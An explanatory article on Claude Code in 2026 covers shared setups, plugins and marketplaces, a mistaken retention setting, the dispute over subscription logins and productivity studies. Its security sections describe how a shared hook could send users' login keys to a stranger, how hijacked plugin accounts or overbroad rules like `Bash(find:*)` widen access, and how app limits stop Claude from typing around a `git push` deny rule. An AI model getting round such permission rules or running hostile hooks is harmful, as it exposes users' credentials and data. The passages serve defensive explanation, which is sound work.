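Claude can also control other programs on the computer if the user turns this on. It does so only when it has no better tool, such as a connector for the service or a command that will do the job. The user must approve each program, and the app further limits what Claude can do in some of them. Claude can look at a browser window but not click in it. In a terminal window it can click but not type, so it can't get around a rule against `git push` by typing the command there.

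Some of the January setups still need the terminal. The app has no equivalent of `claude -p`, so Carson's two nightly jobs wouldn't run in it as he wrote them, although a user can schedule similar tasks there. The app also lacks agent teams and the `dontAsk` permission mode. Anthropic still calls the terminal version the most complete for scripting and similar work, and recommends the app to people who want to review changes visually. A user can have both open at once, even on the same project.

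## Sharing setups: project files, plugins and marketplaces

A Claude Code setup consists mostly of ordinary files, so users can share it by giving others those files. In January 2026, they did this in three ways.

| Way | How another user gets the setup | How later corrections arrive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files committed to a project | They come with the project | With the next download of the project |
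| Plugin | The user installs it from a marketplace | With the next update of the plugin |
| Settings copied from a post | The user pastes them in or asks Claude to | Only if the user goes back and checks |

### Files that travel with the project

A shared CLAUDE.md reaches everyone who downloads the project, and the rest of the setup can travel the same way. Anthropic's *Explore the .claude directory* tells teams to commit the project's files to Git and keep personal ones in the home folder. A team that runs an online shop might share these:

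- `.claude/settings.json`, with a rule against `git push` and a hook that formats the code
- `.claude/commands/deploy.md`, with the deployment steps
- `.mcp.json`, with a connection to the orders database

The last of these might look like this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "orders": {
      "command": "node",
      "args": ["tools/orders-server.js"],
      "env": { "ORDERS_KEY": "${ORDERS_KEY}" }
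    }
  }
}
```

Claude Code starts the server from a script in the project and takes the key from each person's own computer, so the team doesn't have to put the key in Git, where anyone with access to the project could read it.

Someone who wants different settings in one project can put them in `.claude/settings.local.json`, which stays out of Git. If settings conflict, the local file overrides the project file, which overrides the file in the home folder. Settings from an organization's IT department override nearly everything.

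Most lists merge instead, so a programmer's own allow rules add to the team's. Deny rules take precedence over allow rules, so allowing pushes in a personal file doesn't cancel the shared rule against `git push`. A programmer could delete the rule from the shared file, but Git would record the change.

### One plugin, from repository to session

Project files help only the people who work on that project. Anthropic released plugins on 9 October 2025, in version 2.0.12, so that users could reuse parts of a setup across projects. According to a copy of the release notes at Claude Fast, Anthropic released a second version the same day because the `/plugin` command didn't work in one build. *Plugins the marketplace* (2026) distinguishes plugins from skills: "You install plugins; you use skills."

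Suppose the shop's programmers want to use their release routine in a second project. They create a GitHub repository called `shop-tools`:

```
shop-tools/
  .claude-plugin/marketplace.json
  release/
    .claude-plugin/plugin.json
    skills/release-notes/SKILL.md
    commands/deploy.md
    hooks/hooks.json
```

The `release` folder is the plugin, and the names of its subfolders tell Claude Code what each part is. The `marketplace.json` file at the top makes the repository a marketplace, which is simply a catalogue. This one has a single entry:

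```json
{
  "name": "shop-tools",
  "owner": { "name": "Shop team" },
  "plugins": [
    {
      "name": "release",
      "source": "./release",
      "description": "Release notes and deployment"
    }
  ]
}
```

The `source` line gives the plugin's location, which here is a folder in the same repository. It could also be a different repository, so a marketplace can list plugins that its owner didn't write. A colleague then types two commands:

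```
/plugin marketplace add shop-team/shop-tools
/plugin install release@shop-tools
```

The first fetches the catalogue. The second looks up `release` in it and copies the plugin to the colleague's computer. The three parts then behave much as they would if the colleague had written them by hand:

- The deployment command becomes `/release:deploy`. The prefix keeps it apart from a `/deploy` in another plugin.
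- Claude loads the skill when somebody asks for release notes.
- The hook runs whether or not the colleague remembers installing it.

By default, the plugin works in all of the colleague's projects. The team can also name the marketplace in the project's `settings.json`, and Claude Code will then offer the plugin to anyone who opens the project and trusts the folder. Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* says that marketplaces can also track versions and deliver updates automatically. *Marketplace plugin system*, the documentation for another coding agent, says that agent can also install plugins from the same marketplaces.

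### Collections that spread in January

Many users skipped marketplaces and took parts from somebody else's collection. Daniel San's claude-code-templates fitted well into a post on X because each item needs only one line. This is the line he gave for the hook that blocks dangerous commands:

```
npx claude-code-templates@latest --hook=security/dangerous-command-blocker --yes
```

`npx` downloads a program from npm, the main site for JavaScript packages, and runs it immediately. `--hook` chooses the item, and `--yes` skips the confirmation. `@latest` fetches the newest version, so two people who run the same line a month apart may get different code, and neither sees it before it runs. Users therefore have to place a lot of trust in the safety tool's installer, as they do with much JavaScript software.

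"The Shorthand Guide to Everything Claude Code" was a long post by a developer who had used the tool daily for ten months and had won a hackathon that Anthropic co-hosted. It described the developer's whole setup, including nine subagents, eight files of rules, 14 plugins and 14 MCP servers, and an accompanying GitHub repository held the files. The developer kept only four or five of the plugins and five or six of the servers switched on at a time, and warned that too many tools could shrink a 200,000-token context window to 70,000. Tool search, which arrived in mid-January, made much of that switching unnecessary.

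Some of the guide's examples wouldn't have worked if a reader had pasted them in as they stood. One hook suggests using tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions alive, before a long command. Its matcher is an entire expression:

```
tool == "Bash" && tool_input.command matches "(npm|pnpm|yarn|cargo|pytest)"
```

The matcher should be just the tool's name, `Bash`, so this hook would probably never run. The guide also shows skills as single files such as `coding-standards.md`, but Claude Code looks for a folder with a SKILL.md file inside. A reader who asked Claude to adapt the examples to the current documentation would have had a better chance of getting them to work.

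Another popular collection, awesome-claude-code, is a list of links to other people's skills, hooks, commands and tools. Users have to judge each project for themselves.

There were soon too many marketplaces to list by hand. *Claude Code marketplaces* (2026) reports that one directory had indexed 2,919 by March. According to the same post, nobody verified their quality, and the directory's sponsored listings were advertisements, not endorsements. The count is also a poor guide to the number of useful plugins, since a repository with a single plugin counts as a marketplace.

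### Anthropic's own marketplaces

Anthropic runs several marketplaces, which differ in who wrote the plugins and how it checks them.

| Marketplace | Contents | How users get it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `claude-plugins-official` | Plugins that Anthropic has accepted into its main directory, such as the GitHub integration | Already in Claude Code |
| `claude-community` | Outside developers' plugins that have passed automated checks | Users add it |
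| `claude-code-plugins` | Anthropic's examples of what plugins can do | Users add it |

By May 2026, there were also marketplaces for particular fields, including life sciences and financial services, as Scripps AI Enablement noted.

The Shorthand Guide lists its author's 14 plugins. Eight came from the example marketplace, including the Ralph loop, and five came from the official one, including code-simplifier. The other, a search tool called mgrep, came from elsewhere. This is only one person's list, but it suggests that even an experienced enthusiast didn't need thousands of marketplaces.

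Developers submit plugins for the official directory to Anthropic through a form. Anthropic now says it checks each version before it goes live, and people can use a listed plugin in chat, Cowork and Claude Code.

Around the end of January, Anthropic extended plugins to Cowork and published 11 that its own staff had built and used. Ten covered productivity, enterprise search, sales, finance, data, legal work, marketing, customer support, product management and biology research. The legal plugin, for instance, reviewed documents, flagged risks and tracked compliance. The eleventh helped users create and customize plugins. Each plugin could combine skills, slash commands, subagents and connections to outside services.

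On 3 February, software, finance and asset-management stocks lost about $285 billion, and Bloomberg linked the fall to Anthropic's new plugins. Mowshowitz thought the reaction made little sense, because anyone who considered Claude a threat to software companies already had good reason to a month earlier. The plugins packaged abilities that Claude already had, and a Claude Code user could have written similar instructions in January.

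### A copied setting that deleted history

Claude Code saves a transcript of every session on the user's computer and, by default, deletes it after 30 days. Many users want to keep transcripts longer, either to resume old work or to look up how Claude solved a problem. The `cleanupPeriodDays` setting controls how long Claude Code keeps them.

In his third January post, Mowshowitz said he couldn't think of a good reason not to keep sessions indefinitely, and advised readers to have Claude Code set the value to 0. *Claude settings*, an unofficial guide, explains that 0 deleted all existing transcripts and stopped Claude Code from saving new ones. The mistake was understandable, since 0 means "no limit" in many programs.

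Willison (2025) had already published a better answer on 22 October. He had 379 megabytes of transcripts and called the default "nasty". Users couldn't turn deletion off, he wrote, but they could postpone it for 274 years:

```json
{
  "cleanupPeriodDays": 99999
}
```

| Value | Effect in January 2026 | Effect since April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not set | Deletes transcripts after 30 days | The same |
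| 0 | Deletes them all and saves no more | Claude Code rejects the value |
| 99999 | Keeps them for about 274 years | The same |

Anthropic changed how Claude Code treats 0 in version 2.1.89, released on 1 April. The *Changelog* acknowledges that the value had "silently disabled transcript persistence", so anyone who had followed the advice might not have noticed until they tried to reopen a session. A leftover 0 may now do what Mowshowitz intended, at least for a while, because current versions pause the cleanup when they can't determine how long to keep the files.

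Errors like this are hard to correct once people have copied them. Another unofficial page, *Cleanup & Retention*, still wrongly said in the spring that 0 kept transcripts indefinitely. *Claude Code Practical Guide 5* misspelled the setting's name as `cleanup_period_days`, so its readers probably kept the 30-day default without realizing it.

Other users lost history without copying anything. dev.ua, citing The Register, described a series of GitHub complaints from users whose transcripts had vanished. Anthropic answered that the retention limit was a security measure and that its instructions stated it clearly. Claude Code deletes expired transcripts when it starts. Classmethod's *I investigated the storage location and retention period (cleanupPeriodDays) of Claude Code* points out that raising the retention period later doesn't bring them back.

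Anthropic has a point about security, because the transcripts are unencrypted text and contain whatever passed through Claude's tools. If Claude opened a `.env` file, the passwords in it are in the transcript, and with Willison's setting they could stay there long after the user has forgotten them. A user can lower this risk by blocking Claude from reading such files, or by keeping transcripts for one year instead of 274. In the current version, the `claude purge` command also deletes the stored history of a single project.

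### What a shared setup can run

A bad value for `cleanupPeriodDays` loses data, but a shared setup can do worse because parts of it are programs. Suppose somebody downloads an unfamiliar project whose settings contain this hook:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "SessionStart": [{
      "hooks": [{ "type": "command", "command": "./tools/setup.sh" }]
    }]
  }
}
```

If the user agrees to trust the folder, Claude Code runs the script at the start of each session. The script might install the project's packages or send the user's login keys to a stranger. Claude can't stop it, because hooks run without the model. An MCP server in `.mcp.json` is also a program that starts on the user's computer.

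Skills and slash commands can run code, though they look safer because they are mostly text. Any inline commands they contain, such as those in Cherny's `/commit-push-pr`, run before the model reads anything. Version 2.1.91, released in April, let users turn off inline commands, but it also let plugins include ready-to-run programs, which gave plugins another way to run code.

Even a permission rule can be more dangerous than it looks. A reader might copy `Bash(find:*)` from somebody's list of safe commands because `find` is a command for locating files. But `find` can also delete the files it locates or run another program on each one, and until 17 April the rule approved those uses too.

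Anthropic has also fixed flaws in Claude Code itself that could matter when someone opens a stranger's project. An April update fixed a flaw that could have let a specially written file name insert a command into the feature that opens files in the user's editor. Another update that month fixed a similar flaw in the code that looks for language tools.

A plugin can cause harm even if its author isn't malicious. Red Hat's *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (2026) warns that users trust the author's entire release process with the same access they have themselves. If an attacker takes over the author's GitHub account, the next automatic update can make a harmless plugin harmful. *Claude Code plugin marketplace*, guidance from Defra, the British government's environment department, accepted that plugins could speed teams up considerably but did not yet approve them for delivery work.

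Anthropic has added several safeguards:

- **A list of contents.** Before installing a plugin, users can see which commands, subagents, skills, hooks and servers it would add, according to Anthropic's *Discover plugins*. For plugins in the official marketplace, they can also see an estimate of how much context it would take up.
- **Fixed versions.** In the community marketplace, Anthropic ties each plugin to one exact commit that has passed its screening. An attacker who later changes the repository doesn't change what new users install.
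- **Reserved names.** Anthropic keeps names such as `claude-plugins-official` for itself and blocks imitations such as `official-claude-plugins`. Claude Code checks the name each time it loads a marketplace.
- **Company controls.** Since March, staff have been unable to install or enable a plugin that their organization has blocked.
- **Limits on project files.** Claude Code ignores some settings when they come from a project. Anthropic's *Settings reference* gives the example of the menu for choosing a model, which a downloaded project can't relabel.

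Fixed versions help most against a hijacked account, but they cover only the files in the plugin. The Shorthand Guide's configuration starts two servers with `npx` and `@latest`, and a plugin that did the same would download new code whichever commit Anthropic had screened. Similarly, the list of contents shows that a plugin has a hook, but not whether the hook is safe.

The hooks, server settings and scripts in a plugin from an unfamiliar author are worth reading first, since those can run without any decision by Claude. A user who can't read code could start with the official marketplace, or ask Claude to write the skill instead of installing a stranger's.

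### The dispute over subscription logins

Some users wanted to use Claude's models without Claude Code. OpenCode, a free and open-source coding agent, let people log in with their Claude subscription. It received a token, which stands in for a password, and sent it to Anthropic's servers with labels that made the requests look as if they came from Claude Code.

The attraction was the price. Developers who connect their own programs to Claude normally do so through Anthropic's API and pay for each token of text. A subscription cost a fixed amount, up to $200 a month at the time. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* quotes a Hacker News user who said a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 worth of tokens at API prices.

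Anthropic blocked these logins on 9 January at about 02:20 UTC, according to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, by a developer who kept OpenCode as a backup. OpenCode, Cline, RooCode and other tools began showing an error saying the login was "only authorized for use with Claude Code". Anthropic had given no notice. Its filters also banned some subscribers by mistake, and PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non-official Claude API connections* (2026) reported that the company had lifted all the bans it knew of.

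Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team said the outside tools caused bugs and unusual usage patterns that Anthropic couldn't diagnose, and that users then blamed Claude. Many developers thought the real reason was money. An agent that works all night uses far more computing power than a person typing requests, and demand for Claude was already growing faster than Anthropic could add servers. Both reasons could be true, but Anthropic's later decisions dealt mostly with cost.

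David Heinemeier Hansson, creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the block "very customer hostile". Some people cancelled their subscriptions. OpenCode quickly added support for ChatGPT subscriptions, with OpenAI's help, and launched its own $200 plan, which reportedly gave access to Claude through a business API.

Others defended Anthropic. A developer known as banteg called the block the gentlest response possible, since the company could have closed the accounts or charged their owners API prices. Mowshowitz argued that the terms had always forbidden this use and that Anthropic had tolerated a loophole that probably lost it money. He also corrected the programmer George Hotz and others who claimed that Anthropic had cut off services such as OpenRouter. Those services paid for the API, which still worked.

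The defenders seem right that this use broke the rules, and the makers of tools that imitated Claude Code must have known they were taking a risk. Their users had less reason to know, because Anthropic had let the logins work for months and did not promise to explain the policy on the login screen until after the block. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic blocks Claude consumer OAuth tokens from use in third-party agents* (2026) reported that the company rewrote its terms in February to state the restriction explicitly. Mowshowitz himself agreed that Anthropic could have communicated better.

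The policy kept changing for the rest of the year. On 4 April, Anthropic broadened its ban on using subscriptions with outside agents, citing the strain on its systems. The main target was OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people left running day and night. The Chinese outlet 字母榜's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026) cites an estimate that more than 135,000 copies were running at the time.

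In May, Anthropic said it would allow outside agents again but charge their use to a separate monthly credit. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) described many critical replies, while OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex. The change was due on 15 June, but Anthropic suspended it about two hours after announcing that it had taken effect.

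That left it unclear whether outside apps still drew on subscription limits. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* said in June that they did. But three weeks later, Junaid (2026), in *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, described logging in to an outside agent called Pi and seeing a warning that he would pay by the token. Perhaps the June notice covered only apps built with Anthropic's own toolkit, the Agent SDK.

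The current rule is clearer for developers. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* says that subscription logins are for Claude Code and Anthropic's other apps. Outside developers may not offer a Claude login in their products or send requests through their users' individual plans. They should use API keys, which Anthropic bills by the token.

| What the user runs | What pays for it now |
| --- | --- |
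| Claude Code in the terminal or the desktop app | The subscription |
| The user's own scripts with `claude -p`, signed in with the plan | The subscription |
| OpenCode or another outside agent with an API key | Payment by the token |

Ryan Carson's method of running jobs overnight therefore still works on a subscription if the user runs them through `claude -p`. Since 7 October, the Max, Ultra and Team plans have also included monthly API credit. OpenCode users on those plans should be able to spend the credit on Claude, but they pay the full API price once it runs out.

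## What users built, and whether the setup repaid the time

In January 2026, people posted their Claude Code settings and the things they had made with the tool. Much of what they made was software for one person. A user named Fernando asked whether anyone spending thousands of dollars on Claude Code had shipped anything of note. Jeffrey Emanuel, who wrote one of the command blockers, replied that many thousands of people used his recent software. deepfates thought the question was outdated because a program now only had to be useful to the person who asked for it. On that view, a tool is worth making if it saves its owner more effort than it took to make.

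### Small tools that worked

Mowshowitz built a Chrome extension to automate the chores of publishing his newsletter. On Substack, it makes a table of contents with working links, removes blank sections and inserts standard links from a list. It also copies finished posts to WordPress and X. To quote a post from X, he uses one keystroke to copy it and another to paste it as a formatted quotation with a link back.

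He had built part of this earlier with Cursor, an AI code editor, by reading a lot of code and fixing it by hand, but got stuck. He got stuck again with Google's Antigravity and Gemini 3. With Claude Code and Opus 4.5, new features usually worked on the first or second try. He estimated that the extension saved him about ten minutes a day, and said it was the only reason he could post his articles to X. He doesn't know the programming language it uses, but he can usually track down bugs because he knows what each step is supposed to do.

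His earlier failures don't show that the third attempt worked because of Claude Code. The Cursor version used older models, so he had changed both the model and the harness, and by the third attempt he also had a clearer idea of what he wanted.

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, couldn't program anything more complicated than HTML. His article *The project that turned me into a Claude Code believer* describes his first project, a personal website with hints of pixel art. Claude built a working prototype within a couple of minutes. Over the next hour, Newton asked in plain English for a menu of links, a photo, a loading animation and sections that fetch his latest articles and podcast episodes. A simple blog then took half a day, because Claude had to navigate several online services in the browser and asked for permission at every step.

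A week later, Platformer's *Claude Code for writers* presented five tools, starting with the website. Another was a searchable archive of the newsletter. Claude exported 818 editions into text files arranged by date, and Newton can now ask when he last wrote a column about Grok and get an answer with links. He had wanted this for nearly five years, and Claude built it in less than half an hour. Newton disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, and said OpenAI's and Google's tools should be able to handle similar projects. He expected to keep using the tools, but he was writing after only a few days, too early to know whether he would.

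Jasmine Sun, a writer who had never used a terminal, took a while to think of a project, until she noticed that she kept turning audio and video into text. Her request, quoted in *claude code psychosis* (Sun, 2026), listed the steps she had been doing by hand: extract the transcript of a YouTube podcast, have Gemini clean it up with her prompt, and save the result. After a few exchanges she had a web app that produced tidy transcripts with chapters and takeaways. She later added a Windows XP toolbar and a choice of fonts, including Wingdings.

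Some of the most useful requests were one-off jobs. Jake Eaton gave Claude Code the raw data from his PhD and a short prompt, and in 20 minutes it recreated about a third of an analysis that had taken him three months. He already knew what the answer should look like, as Dogan did with her orchestrator. Kaj Sotala had Claude move data from one spreadsheet file to another, then decided it was silly to use a language model for this and asked for a Python script instead. The script worked well, and he can run it again without paying for tokens.

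### Projects that needed an expert

Mowshowitz's other project that month went worse. He wanted to rebuild Aikido, his old system for estimating each side's chances in sports so he could bet. Claude found and downloaded the data, once a large part of the work, and quickly produced something that partly worked. Then so many things went wrong that he gave up on building it from loose descriptions. Small errors in the odds lose money because other bettors and bookmakers are also trying to win, and the original had depended on fiddly, counterintuitive choices. He decided to recover the original program and its data from an old computer and have Claude start from there.

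Noam Brown's poker program, the one with the always-fold bug, works out the best play in the last round of betting. He made one version with Codex and another with Claude Code. Both tools let him work much faster, but they made mistakes that he needed his expertise to correct. Codex's optimized version ran six times faster than Claude Code's.

Brown, who knew little about graphical interfaces, also asked both agents for one. After a dozen rounds, neither had built what he asked for or told him whether it was possible. Although he could recognize wrong answers about poker, he couldn't tell whether the problem with the interface was the code or his request.

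A commenter on LessWrong who was building a moderately complicated app with exact requirements had no doubt that asking Opus 4.5 about design saved time. They were less sure about letting Claude Code write the program. It could process a complicated but well-specified data structure, and it could pass simple data through a complicated program, but they didn't trust it to handle complicated data and a complicated program in the same task.

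Nearly every edit also left unneeded code, such as an unused function, a check for a situation that could never arise, or the remains of a failed fix. The commenter regularly had to straighten things out by hand. They advised undoing a bad change and splitting the task into smaller pieces, because repairs only added to the mess. They were confident of a speedup on short projects but didn't know whether it would last a month.

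*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, offers some support for this complaint. Their code's complexity rose by 25.1% on average, more than the faster pace of work could explain, while the gain in speed was temporary. Those projects used older tools than Opus 4.5, so the size of the effect may be different now.

People also understand less of what an agent writes for them. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students programmed a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code, and the others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent's users finished faster and more accurately but did much worse on questions about their own code. When they had to add features without the agent, they did little better than the other group, although they had started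 with a better program.

Newton said he didn't understand his website's code and wasn't certain it mattered. For a website, he is probably right, because he can see whether the page looks as it should and ask an agent to change it. That check isn't enough for a betting system, which can look fine and still give bad odds. The students' agent ran on GPT-4.1, an old model, but a stronger one wouldn't necessarily help users understand the code, since they would have even less reason to read it.

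### The argument over customization

Sun thought most posts about setting up Claude Code resembled the early fuss over "prompt engineering" for ChatGPT. In her view, users get 90% of the value with no special setup, and experts should stop scaring beginners by telling them they need more than plain English.

The tools that worked mostly support her view. She, Newton and Eaton described what they wanted and corrected the result where necessary, and none of them credited a hook, a skill or a plugin. The failures are only weak evidence against it. No plugin contained Mowshowitz's old betting program, and Brown's agents lacked a poker player's judgement rather than an extension. However, the 90% figure isn't meant literally, and these were mostly new projects with a single user.

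Sun's own first evening with the tool also shows that a little setup helps. Claude seemed stupid to her until she realized she was using Haiku, a smaller model, and switching to Opus 4.5 took her ten minutes. She spent another ten learning how to undo her typing. She couldn't understand the permission requests, so she kept choosing "Yes and don't ask again". Five minutes with an experienced user would have spared her most of this.

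More elaborate setups are easiest to justify for people who repeat the same work all day. Cherny's command for opening pull requests is worth the time it took to set up because his team runs it constantly. *Hyperproductivity* (Newman, 2025) describes teams whose output was reportedly growing every week, and who had built tools around their own way of working instead of relying on Claude Code as it came. But Newman heard about these teams because they were doing well, and he would have been less likely to hear about a team that built just as many tools and gained nothing.

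*Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (Digital Humanities Now, 2026) quotes Armin Ronacher, who later reported mixed results with loops, on two months of excessive prompting when he hardly slept and made many tools. He felt really good about some of them, then realized he wasn't using them.

In January, people were already joking about the time spent on setup. A user called near wrote that men would go on a weekend bender with Claude Code and end up with only "a more optimized claude setup". Another, palcu, admitted to spending an hour on a settings file. A forum commenter knew many people who were building the ultimate system for organizing all knowledge, with no visible result except that they talked about it more.

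In *Claude Codes #3*, Mowshowitz advised optimizing only for a clear target and building each piece when it was needed. Someone who perfects the setup first can't yet know what the work will require. Two weeks later, he replied to Sun that the right setup "pays big dividends over time", but that beginners should start quickly and customize later. He and Sun agreed on what beginners should do and differed mainly on how much there was to gain from customizing later.

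Mowshowitz's test, whether the user has a clear target, fits these cases well. His extension replaced chores he was already doing every day, and Sun's transcript maker replaced something she did repeatedly. Sun had less success when she asked Claude to find text messages she had forgotten to answer. It found them, but she realized she hadn't wanted to reply. She concluded that many of her problems weren't "software-shaped", and that Claude Code had so far lowered her productivity at work and probably delayed her essay by a week. Mowshowitz also said in early January that he was getting less done while he set things up, though he expected that to change.

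### A break-even sum

A setup that took 20 hours to build and saved ten minutes every working day would break even after 120 working days, or 24 weeks. If it was ready in the second week of January, it would break even around the end of June.

The ten minutes is Mowshowitz's estimate for his extension. The 20 hours is only an example, since he didn't say how long the extension took. The result changes a lot with small changes in the assumptions:

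| Assumption | Net minutes saved per working day | Working days to recover 20 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The basic case | 10 | 120 |
| The user overestimated the saving by a factor of two | 5 | 240 |
| The setup needs half an hour of repairs a week | 4 | 300 |
| Six colleagues share it and each saves ten minutes | 60 | 20 |

The second row describes a realistic worry. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found that results were more often positive when developers gave their own impressions than when researchers used objective measures or statistical tests.

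The same is true of repairs. Substack or X can redesign a page and break an extension that depends on its layout. Settings for Claude Code itself go out of date because Anthropic keeps building features that replace them. Anyone who built a routine in early January for switching MCP servers on and off had little use for it once tool search arrived, long before the 24 weeks were up.

The sum also leaves out money. Ftrain's *Claude Code for Web Ruined My Brain* puts the cost of five weekend projects at $150, though the author had $1,000 in promotional credits. A finished program can be cheap to run, as Sotala's script is. One tool saved its user money. A writer in MacStories' *Unexpected Lessons from Claude Code Experiments* had Claude Code make a script that evens out the loudness of podcasts, and cancelled an Adobe subscription when the price went up.

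The value of an hour also depends on what the user would otherwise have done with it. The LessWrong commenter pointed out that someone describing a feature to Claude late in the day might otherwise have watched a film, not written the code by hand. Giving up that time matters less than losing an hour from Sun's essay. Some benefits also can't be counted as time saved. Mowshowitz didn't post his articles to X without the extension, so it didn't save him the ten minutes a day that posting by hand would have taken.

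Small tools don't need much use to make up for the time spent building them. Newton's archive took less than half an hour, so if each search saves him five minutes, he recovers that time within six searches. People who spend whole weekends on their setup take far longer to recover the time, and their work is also the most likely to be out of date before they do.

### What larger studies measured

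Personal accounts can't show how the average programmer fared, but researchers tried to measure this in several studies from 2026. The most carefully designed study had problems because developers liked the tools too much. In it, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, paid experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. METR had run the same kind of experiment in early 2025 and began again in August 2025 with newer tools, including Claude Code.

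| Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer ranges include zero effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI could help most. People who ran several agents at once, as Cherny does, also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

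*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) used Microsoft data from the months after the January rush to study engineers who had started using Claude Code or GitHub's rival Copilot CLI by the second week of January. Based on a comparison with colleagues who never adopted either tool, these engineers merged an estimated 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, with a plausible range of 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was still about 20% in March and April, so it wasn't just due to novelty.

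They also compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used the tools on three days than in weeks without them, and 50% more when they used them on five days or more. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because an engineer with many easy tasks may both use the tools more and finish more. The number of pull requests also rises when engineers split work into smaller pieces, and it doesn't measure quality. The three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced them.

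Much of the extra code seems to get held up before release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use. Commits rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous ones. According to Quartz (2026), the interactive agents increased lines of code written by 741% but finished releases by only 20%.

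Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which is well below 1 and means that neither can easily replace the other. Extra code is therefore of limited use until people have reviewed, tested and released it. In four app marketplaces, they found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. A tool such as Mowshowitz's extension could be worthwhile without appearing in those figures, because he made it for himself.

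His work in an unfamiliar language may be part of a wider pattern. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports that GitHub users worked in an average of 0.90 programming languages a month before they took up Claude Code, and in 1.2 more afterward. Claude Code may have made new languages easier to work in, or people may have tried it because a new project required a new language.

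### Separating the setup from the model

None of these results shows how much of the gain came from how people had configured their tools. The engineers at Microsoft could have had elaborate hooks and skills or none at all. Most projects probably have little configuration. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md was often the only kind a project contained.

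One result from Microsoft is tentative evidence that it matters how well a tool fits the workplace. Engineers who used only Copilot CLI merged 24.9% more pull requests in the weeks they used it, compared with 11.4% more for those who used only Claude Code, although public opinion at the time favoured Claude Code. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that Copilot CLI may suit the way Microsoft's engineers work because Microsoft owns it. They also suggest that people may have used the two tools for different kinds of tasks, and their data aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

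Benchmarks that hold the model fixed show that the software around it, called the harness, can matter a great deal. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a model 169 programming tasks with a context window of only 20,480 tokens, about a tenth of the usual size in January. The model solved 43 tasks with the full history in the window. It solved 72 when the harness shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. Three other models also improved with the same changes.

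But more software doesn't always help. *Agent Skill Evolution* cites a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues that tested one model with 35 successive releases of a harness. Tokens per task rose by more than 70%, but the share of tasks solved didn't increase significantly.

Both experiments changed the harness itself, which is mostly the job of a company like Anthropic. Users make smaller additions, which many comparisons leave out. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), for example, tested several models and harnesses without added skills, MCP servers or custom prompts. It also paired Claude Code with only one model, so its results can't separate the effect of Claude Code from that of the model.

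The closest evidence on users' own additions comes from the tests of instruction files and skills. Instruction files made little difference to success, while skills helped when they supplied a method the model lacked. In those tests, agents worked alone on set tasks, so the results couldn't include the time a person saves by not repeating an instruction or spends on a settings file.

*The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for a study of how configuration affects an agent's choices, said in June that there were no controlled studies in realistic agentic coding. The tests of instruction files are exceptions, but the claim still seems true of studies with human users. A direct test would give the same developers the same model and randomly assign each task to either their own setup or the default one. This would avoid METR's main problem,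 because nobody would have to give up AI. An individual can do something similar by switching off a hook or skill for a week and seeing whether anything gets worse.
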